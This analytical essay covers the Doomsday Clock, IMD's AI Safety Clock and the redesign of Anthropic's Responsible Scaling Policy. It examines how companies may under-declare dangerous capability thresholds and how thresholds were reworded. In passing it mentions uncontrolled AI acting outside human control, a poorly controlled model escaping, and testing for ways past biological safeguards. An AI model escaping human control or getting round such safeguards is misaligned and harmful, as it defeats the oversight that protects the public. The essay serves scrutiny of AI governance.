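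### Why the steps became so small

The board has run out of room once, at the safe end. Langsdorf's design showed only the last 15 minutes before midnight. John Simpson, one of the Bulletin's founders, said nobody expected to need more than that in their lifetimes. In 1991 the board put the hand at 17 minutes, outside the part of the clock face that Langsdorf had drawn. The board can't do the same at the dangerous end, because no setting lies beyond midnight. It can only divide the remaining time more finely. It moved the hand by half a minute in 2017 and began to give the time in seconds in 2020. Since 2018 the settings have been 120, 100, 90, 89 and 85 seconds to midnight.

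One explanation for this series is that the danger has grown, and the 2026 statement gives plenty of evidence for that. In 2025 three conflicts involved nuclear-armed states: Russia's war in Ukraine, 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan, and Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Nobody knew what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several weapons. The last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals was about to expire. Carbon dioxide levels were at a new high, as they will be every year until emissions fall a long way, so until then they push the hand only toward midnight.

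All this could justify moving towards midnight, but it doesn't explain how far the clock moved each time. The war in Ukraine was the main reason for a move of ten seconds in 2023. In 1968, regional wars and the arrival of two new nuclear powers led to a move of five minutes. If a second always stood for the same amount of danger, the increase in danger before the 1968 move would have been 30 times as large as the increase before the 2023 move, which very few people would believe.

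The lack of room before midnight better explains how far the hand moves. A board that removed the same fraction of the remaining time at every move would take smaller and smaller steps, however bad the news, and would never reach midnight. The board did almost exactly this from 2017 to 2020, when its three moves removed 17%, 20% and 17% of the time left. The next three removed 10%, 1% and 4.5%, so its moves have become smaller even relative to the time left. If the board had continued to remove a sixth each time, its four moves since 2018 would have brought the hand to about 58 seconds instead of 85.

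Its language has not become milder to match. When the board moved the hand by one second in 2025, it said that even this should count as a sign of "extreme danger" because the world was already so close to the precipice. The same distance on the dial thus means more when the hand is close to midnight, which is roughly what critics of a bounded scale would say. Still, at its average pace since 2020, 15 seconds in six years, the hand would need another 34 years to reach midnight.

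A less flattering explanation is that the Bulletin needs a new record to hold the world's attention. Michael Lemonick observes in Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* that most people never think about the Bulletin, but every movement of the hand makes headlines around the world. In 2018 Lawrence Krauss, then on the board, described the Clock as a tool for getting a day of press attention, in an article that techyes carries. The four-second move in January 2026 produced reports of a record, including Levy's *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) and UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

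The run of records is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because once the hand is at its closest point yet, any further move towards midnight sets a record, whatever the motive. The board also left the hand unmoved in 2016, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024, passing up five chances to make news by moving it. But it may not need to move the hand to make news. It announced an unchanged setting in *A new abnormal* (2019), and the Bulletin's president called the situation a pernicious and dangerous departure from earlier times.

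On balance, recent events are enough to explain why the hand moved forward, and the lack of room left before midnight best explains why it moved so little. The board's desire for attention probably influences how it presents its decision, but the record of the settings themselves can largely be explained without that desire.

Better evidence could change that view. Before each annual meeting, members could write down the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe within ten years, and the Bulletin could publish the figures some years later. If the estimates rose steadily while the clock's steps shrank, the scale would be the cause of the smaller steps. If the hand moved in years when the estimates were flat, especially when press coverage or donations had been falling, the attention explanation would look much stronger. The Bulletin could also publish records of its meetings, which would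 show whether members talk about saving room on the clock for later moves.

A major new arms treaty would also test whether the board follows the danger. If it does, it should be willing to move the hand back by minutes, as it did in 1988 and 1991. Moving it back only a few seconds would suggest that the board had become reluctant to leave the dangerous end of the scale. Publicity alone is little help in predicting which way the hand will move, since Lemonick finds that moves in either direction make headlines.

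### Critics and the Bulletin's replies

Lemonick's main complaint is that the Clock doesn't gauge anything measurable. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group sceptical of apocalyptic warnings, suggests that the exact setting may reflect nothing more objective than the board's mood. The Bulletin answers with Benedict's comparison to a doctor. Doctors do use judgement, and nobody dismisses a diagnosis because it didn't come from a formula, but a second doctor can examine the same patient against the same published criteria, and the patient's later health will often show who was right. A setting of 85 seconds can't be checked this way, because the Bulletin publishes its reasons but no criteria for matching conditions to times.

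Critics also call the Clock a scare tactic with a political purpose. Benedict replied in 2015 that survival is not a partisan cause, and that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight almost as often as towards it. Her first point is fair, although the 2026 statement does single out the Trump administration's policies on climate and AI for criticism. Her second was exaggerated even then, as the hand had moved away from midnight eight times and towards it 13 times. The board has moved the hand six more times since, always towards midnight, and last moved it back in 2010.

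Another common objection is that the Bulletin has been warning of doom for decades and the world is still here. Benedict answered that leaders had heeded the warnings and negotiated treaties. That may be true, but the same answer would also excuse a warning that had been wrong all along. A better defence is that surviving the 68 years from 1947 to 2015 is weak evidence against a constant 1% annual risk of catastrophe, though it is strong evidence against one of 10%. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through that period unharmed would be 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50%.

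Some critics object to combining such different threats. The journalist Josh Keating asked, again as quoted in The National Interest, "When we hit climate midnight, how will we know it?" Benedict responded that the threats are intertwined. More nuclear power could reduce emissions but spread the materials for weapons, and a warmer world with less fresh water could have more wars. She compared asking which threat is greater to arguing in a burning house over whether smoke or a falling timber would be the worse way to die. This is a good argument for working on both problems, but it doesn't answer Keating's question about what the end of the scale would look like for a danger that arrives gradually.

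The Bulletin's staff don't accept that the Clock preaches despair. In a June 2026 interview, *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (Farah, 2026), the Bulletin's editor maintained that the threat is real but that human goodness will win out. The Clock's annual statements also end with steps that leaders could take. The research on frightening messages bears on whether alarming people makes them more likely to take such steps.

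### AI in the 2026 statement

The board treats AI mainly as something that makes older dangers worse. In its 2026 statement, it refers to "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, and says AI could help design new pathogens against which people have no defence. It also expects AI to spread disinformation, making it harder for the public to discuss the other threats.

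The most detailed concern is military. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a companion to the main statement, describes AI for logistics and planning as relatively benign but expresses concern about its role in commanding nuclear forces. The head of the US Strategic Command had promised that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but allowed that AI might become part of the systems that inform that decision. The board objects that a person who relies too heavily on advice from a system nobody can inspect may not be much of a safeguard. It also criticises the US government for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. It recommends that the United States, Russia and China discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command, and that countries cooperate to stop people from using AI to create biological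 threats.

The board didn't say which AI capabilities would move the hand, or how much of the four-second move was due to AI, so the Clock doesn't show how close the board thinks AI is to being catastrophic. The statement predates both company declarations of 2026. Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date of the next setting, which will be the board's first chance to respond to them.

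### What midnight means

Midnight on the Doomsday Clock represents the catastrophe itself. When Rabinowitch moved the hand to two minutes to midnight in 1953, the Bulletin wrote of atomic explosions striking midnight "from Moscow to Chicago". Nobody is meant to announce midnight, because the announcement would be false before a nuclear war and useless after it.

In the decision model, a declaration that arrives with the catastrophe averts none of the harm, so e = 0. The cut-off (K + F)/(eM + F) then becomes (K + F)/F, which is never below 100%, so even an honest board that cared only about the public would never set the Clock to midnight. The Clock's long stay near midnight is therefore no evidence of under-declaration. Its lesser settings are no evidence either, because the board has published no criteria to judge them against.

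No action depends on the Clock's setting either, since no government has agreed to do anything at 85 seconds that it wouldn't do at 89. This leaves the board free to be candid, but it also means nobody has to resolve a disagreement about whether the setting is right.

On IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, midnight represents a critical point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning highly capable AI that acts outside human control, "could inflict significant harm". The word "could" puts midnight before the harm, unlike on the Doomsday Clock, so IMD might announce midnight while people still had time to respond. Refusing to do so could in principle be a case of under-declaration.

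IMD's researchers track how well AI reasons, how independently it operates, how far it can act on the physical world, and how it is regulated. They combine expert opinion with a dashboard that draws on more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. They set their clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had moved it to 24 before IMD (2025) announced a move to 20 in September 2025. IMD (2026) moved it to 18 minutes on 16 March 2026, citing the spread of AI agents and the use of AI in critical infrastructure and the military. IMD openly seeks mainstream media coverage to raise awareness and influence policy.

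The hand moved 11 minutes in 18 months. At that pace it would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. IMD doesn't claim to predict when uncontrolled AI will arrive, but this extrapolation shows how soon its researchers may have to choose between announcing midnight, slowing the hand and redrawing the scale. If the steps shrink as midnight approaches while reports of AI progress remain just as dramatic, it will probably be because the clock is running out of room. IMD's published method doesn't define midnight precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the choice was right.

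A company's capability threshold differs from both clocks. OpenAI wrote its Critical level, and Anthropic its research threshold, assuming that some model would eventually cross it and that the company would then announce the crossing. The criteria are public, though imprecise, and the crossing is supposed to come before the harm, while safeguards can still prevent it. A company that kept reporting that it was near such a threshold could not cite the Doomsday Clock as a defense, because that clock is useful only if it stops short of midnight. Unlike the people who set the two clocks, however, the company has made promises that would give it a reason to be reluctant to announce a crossing.

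## When declaring obliges a company to stop

Anthropic made promises of this kind in its RSP. In the version in force from May 2025 to February 2026, it committed not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and specified which level each capability threshold required.

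The lower threshold for weapons covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. It required ASL-3, which meant guarding against misuse and protecting the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and most other attackers. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.) Two higher thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state weapons programme and models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic expected both to require at least ASL-4 security, which would stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights.

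Anthropic specified what it would do if it needed ASL-3 safeguards and didn't have them. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic never published equivalent rules for ASL-4, but it promised to define the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached a higher threshold. Together with the general commitment, this implied a pause if Anthropic reached that threshold without the safeguards ready.

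The company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. That rule favours caution, but it also gives staff the job of arguing that the model is below the threshold so that the company can carry on.

A footnote allowed one exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

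### Why the higher standard looked out of reach

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it believed its safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. By February 2026 it had changed its mind about the higher levels, citing the research organisation RAND. RAND describes its SL5 security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. This supports Anthropic's new position less than it seems to, because Williams and Freund equate ASL-4 security with RAND's less demanding SL4, and Anthropic had said only that it might need something stricter than ASL-4.

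Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models' weights from state-backed attackers by then unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

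Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is a persistent critic of Anthropic, agreed with him. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Habryka wrote that he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not achieve such security, and that they had dismissed him. Another commenter wrote that a company that serves the public has to keep copies of its weights in many data centres connected to the internet, and that giving this up would mean losing nearly all its income. The standard was probably unattainable, since both the man who led the policy's redesign and a strong critic of the company thought so.

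### Karnofsky's testimony

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its RSP and began pushing for a redesign the next month. He thought the old policy had worked well where its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, making models resist attempts to get help with weapons required cooperation between many departments with other priorities, and he doubted that Anthropic would have managed it without something like the RSP.

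The goals for ASL-4, by contrast, were "daunting and abstract", and the urgency had gone. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

He also thought the policy was distorting how the company assessed risk. Everyone knew that declaring a higher threshold crossed could be extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the RSP would then require it to pause or slow down alone, and he expected this to bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, since either declaration would let the company avoid a pause. But he didn't think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls".

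This is what the cost-benefit model predicts. The testimony is useful evidence because it comes from someone who was in a position to know, and it doesn't flatter his employer. Habryka described his dealings with Anthropic on the subject as almost uniformly terrible, but said he had found Karnofsky's comments reasonable and consistent over time.

However, the testimony supports a change that Karnofsky had spent a year promoting. If the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement, that is a good reason to replace it, so he had a motive to notice the pressure and perhaps to describe it vividly. He did not name any model, test or meeting that the pressure affected.

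His denial also deserves some caution, because he advised on how Anthropic applied the policy and because a decision has to be quite bad to count as "unreasonable". When test results are ambiguous, a team can settle every doubt in the company's favour and still make only decisions that a reasonable person could defend. So both parts of his testimony could be true even if Anthropic leaned towards "no". He establishes that the incentive existed and that people inside the company felt it. Drafts of the assessments and records of internal disagreement would show much more about whether the incentive changed any answers.

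The public record contains no clear example. The disputed judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 concerned an intermediate threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing it would not have forced a pause. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. In May 2025, the company had turned on ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer show that they were unnecessary. That consequence was burdensome but manageable, and under the "cannot rule out" standard Anthropic never had to say that a model had definitely crossed the threshold.

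### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

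| Capability | Anthropic's requirement, May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, February 2026 | Recommendation to the industry, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep or improve ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, details to follow | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
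| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security; a case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable also expected | Security research, full records of AI development, tests of models' behaviour, Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with security near RAND level 4 |

Most of the promises in the second column became recommendations in the fourth. Anthropic hasn't weakened the safeguards it already had, as Williams and Freund point out, but it no longer implies that it will stop if it can't build the next set.

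Some conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could halve the time AI progress takes, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It has also promised to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own safeguards are worse. It has not promised to delay in a close race with careless rivals.

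Two kinds of document partly fill the gap. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports give the company's view of the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating high risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how it compares with its competitors, what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on this reasoning.

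### Whether smaller consequences bring more honesty

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find honesty easier once it had removed self-imposed consequences that he considered excessive. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to keep arguing in its Risk Reports either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, it can describe the risk, whatever it is. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because a company that relied on the exception would have a motive to claim that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

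If they are right, Anthropic should have become more willing to declare a threshold crossed after February 2026. In November it announced that it had met its threshold for AI research, when no pause would follow. That fits the prediction, but AI had also become much more capable by then, which would have made a declaration more likely under either policy. Zinner notes that the announcement came in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. Investors can sue over important facts left out of a prospectus, so securities law may have encouraged candour as much as the new RSP did.

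However, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold that the company's August report placed them below. If they had, removing the threat of a pause was not enough to make the company declare it promptly. Publicity, outside scrutiny and pressure from regulators could still discourage a company from declaring.

### Broken promises and weaker signals

Many critics cared less about whether the new policy was sensible than about what Anthropic had gained from the old one. Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment, and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He quoted an earlier exchange in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded someone for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining what the policy said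 at the time, not promising that it would never change.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had always made an exception in case rivals didn't follow suit. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a firm promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. Williams and Freund agree that the exception made every commitment conditional in principle. However, it applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. If Anthropic crossed one first and was unprepared, it could escape its commitment only by rewriting the policy, which it did before the situation arose. The redesign therefore removed a real constraint as well as a misleading impression.

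Karnofsky wanted some friction in revising the RSP, but less than he had encountered. Anthropic has continued to revise it, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new changes to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, and to the rules on redactions and review. Habryka concluded that if-then commitments had failed altogether, and that campaigners should seek rules that take effect immediately rather than only after a trigger is met.

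Removing the requirement to pause also makes a declaration less informative. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have spurred others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway. Having to pause makes a company reluctant to declare, but it also makes people believe the company when it does. Without that requirement, companies should declare more often, but each declaration will be weaker evidence of the company's real opinion.

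Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment can replace much of the lost pressure. He expects managers to be annoyed if their teams miss public goals, and performance reviews to reflect it. He suggests that a runner is better motivated by a personal record than by a world record. The first results are encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological safeguards, almost three months early. But Anthropic set that goal itself and judged that it had met it. Karnofsky's position also has some tension, because he relies on embarrassment to hold Anthropic to its goals but complains that people treat any loosening of a commitment as dishonourable. If they stopped doing so, missing a goal would also be less embarrassing.

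### Pausing alone

Karnofsky's main argument against keeping the promise and using the pause to raise the alarm is that a company can lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can show anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at the start of such a period would be asking the world to react to a danger it couldn't demonstrate, and Karnofsky expected most people to see this as crying wolf.

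He thought that pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He expected some of them to treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also suggested that a company's call for everyone to stop is more credible when that company is winning. He didn't rule out pausing alone, and had written a private document on when it might be right. But he objected to promising a pause in advance, because whether it would help depends on evidence and politics that nobody can specify years ahead.

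This is a strong argument against a pause that starts automatically at the first sign of doubt. It is a weaker argument against pausing in general, because the public may be persuaded partly by what companies are willing to give up. Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would significantly slow AI development on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Later in 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, which is some evidence against that prediction.

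Anthropic has since paused releases without a binding promise to do so. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out voluntary steps by Anthropic alongside principles he would like to see in law. A pause in releases is much less than the old RSP implied, since a company can go on training models and using them internally. It shows that a company can stop part of its business without having committed to it in advance, though the company can also start again whenever it likes.

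### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI still makes a stricter promise, to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework itself, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it.

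OpenAI's conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even when a rival was only about to cross the threshold. But Anthropic's exception also required it to lobby for regulation, which OpenAI's does not. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic now starts with the weaker safeguards instead, and strengthens them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Such clauses are common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer, openly or by implication, to the risk from competitors' models. Strong safeguards on one model do little good if a terrorist can use another, but this reasoning holds only if the terrorist knows about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. It hardly applies to loss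 of control. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2%, assuming their risks are independent.

A company also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from the outside, though it already struggles to judge its own, and errors in one direction save it money. If the rival lowers its standards again, a company that has promised only to stay slightly better can lower its own too, until it decides that the overall risk has risen meaningfully. OpenAI makes that decision about itself. Williams and colleagues observe that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

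These clauses make promises easier to keep, but they can also give every company a reason to let another declare first. A company that is first to declare a threshold crossed has to keep its promises in full, while one that waits for a careless rival to cross it may be able to do less. Once a company has acknowledged a danger and built safeguards against it, weakening those safeguards could also expose the company to lawsuits, because it could no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

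## Uncertain measurements and reworded thresholds

The available tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so even a company with no reason to keep quiet may not know. Anthropic's work on biological weapons risk is an example.

The easiest tests to run ask a model questions about biology. They work well for clearing weak models, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, since making a weapon also takes laboratory skill that the questions don't measure. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous, that every dangerous model would pass, and that 80% of harmless models would pass too. A failure would then rule out the danger, but a pass would raise its probability only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 35%.

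A laboratory trial is more direct. Researchers give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how many complete a relevant task. Such trials are slow, and the company would probably have a stronger model by the time they produced a result. They can also easily be inconclusive, because few beginners succeed with or without help. If 5% would succeed unaided and 10% with the model, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

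Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, and the large trial the company supported was inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic called this position a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low but couldn't make a convincing case that it was high either.

### Safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and a fixed safety margin below each threshold. In October 2024 the company dropped both and required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and because the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

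Under the resulting "cannot rule out" standard, Anthropic applies safeguards once it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. It first did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons.

That was sensible, because waiting for proof would have left the model without those safeguards while the research continued. But the standard also gives the company less reason to determine whether the danger is real. Once the safeguards are in place, the answer changes little for the company, and it can leave the question unresolved for years without breaking a promise. The answer might still matter a lot to a government deciding whether to regulate.

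Anthropic did later come closer to declaring a threshold crossed. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the threshold for known weapons as "likely crossed". (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests.) The safeguards were already in place, so the admission required little further action.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a gap in the company's safeguards. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Acting on "cannot rule out" therefore protected the public less than the May 2025 announcement suggested. Outsiders learned of the gap because Anthropic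 disclosed it, which is some evidence that the company reports unwelcome facts.

### Four wordings of one threshold

Uncertain measurements also give a company legitimate reasons to revise its thresholds, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly. In October 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without help to a "checkpoint", because it had decided that the capability did not justify ASL-3 safeguards after all. Since then, the threshold for automated AI research has changed most often.

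| RSP version | What counts as crossing | Pace used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Upper level: the world's most capable model gains, or is on course to gain, two years' worth of effective computing power in one year | Average for early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | 2018 to 2024 |
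| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and could lead to further acceleration | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but further acceleration must seem likely | Both the pace expected without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace observed without it |

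Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research, and a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job crossed the lower one. On 10 February 2026, the company was finding it hard to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only the upper threshold, so after 24 February a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job no longer crossed any threshold for AI research.

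The burden of proof also moved, which probably matters more than any of the revised definitions. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. Since version 3.1, it considers the research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. Evenly balanced evidence would therefore lead to a declaration under the old rule but not under the new one.

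The April revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), is harder to classify. Anthropic described its changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some changes to the research threshold were substantive. The revision replaced a fixed period of history with an estimate of how fast AI would now be advancing without AI's help. Nobody can observe that pace, so Anthropic gained room for judgement.

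The revision may nevertheless have made the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic had roughly estimated that effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods, grew 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Doubling that pace would have required a yearly gain of about 1,000-fold. In the newer example, the normal yearly gain is 9-fold and a doubled pace is 81-fold. Against a 35-fold baseline, an 81-fold gain would be only about 24% faster than normal, since log 81/log 35 is about 1.24. The 9-fold figure is an illustration and not Anthropic's measurement, but if the true pace without AI is anywhere near that, the company lowered the threshold considerably, which it would not have done if it were trying only to avoid a declaration.

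The July revision could only make the threshold harder to cross, because it added a second comparison and required further acceleration to seem "likely" instead of possible. For example, a company might have made at most 10 units of progress a year before AI helped. If discoveries have since become harder, it might now make 6 units a year without AI and 13 with it. The company would meet the April test because 13 is more than twice what it would make without AI, but it would fail the July test because 13 is less than twice its old record of 10.

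Anthropic gave a coherent reason for excluding such a company. It wants the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress might continue at a steady rate. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

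The timing is still uncomfortable because the stricter wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the models in the August Risk Report. Publishing how the estimates compare with both the April and July wordings would show whether the revision changed the result. In biology, a revision in May 2026 could have made a declaration either more or less likely. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" a capable team to AI that could replace scarce experts, which is more demanding, but it also lowered the scale of harm required from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it.

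### How much help a doubling requires

The policy's example also shows how much more researchers must achieve to double the rate of progress. If the supply of computing still only triples in a year, better methods must contribute a 27-fold gain (81/3), instead of the usual 3-fold, to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers must fit three normal years of improvements in methods into one.

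Ajeya Cotra of METR takes similar reasoning further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Her range for the necessary increase in labour is therefore about 4 to 9, which she raises to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

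She acknowledges that her estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic staff have informally reported that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, AI could be doubling the rate of progress, but if the true figure is three times, AI is probably well short of doubling it. People are not good at judging such differences in their own work, so a survey of staff is a poor way to decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

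In February 2026, Anthropic's first Risk Report relied heavily on such a survey to conclude that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

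METR also objected that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the report if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

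The missing answer and the overlooked possibility both made the model look safer. One would expect this if a company felt pressure to avoid a declaration, but two lapses could easily be carelessness. In METR's view, they did not lead to a missed declaration. Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the company had shared some of it with METR. Anthropic agreed to revise the report, so METR published one review of the original and another of the expected changes.

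### The August report

Six months later, Anthropic's margin was less comfortable. In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering its models as of 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the report also showed capabilities growing at an increasing rate.

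The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which derived its figure of 1.97 from this version, suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the result roughly two instead of less than two.

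That criticism is fair. "Not yet" suggests that Anthropic had measured its distance from the threshold and found that it hadn't reached it. Privately, the company's estimate was almost at the threshold, and it thought it might already have crossed. The public statement may have been its honest best guess, but it left out the most important doubt.

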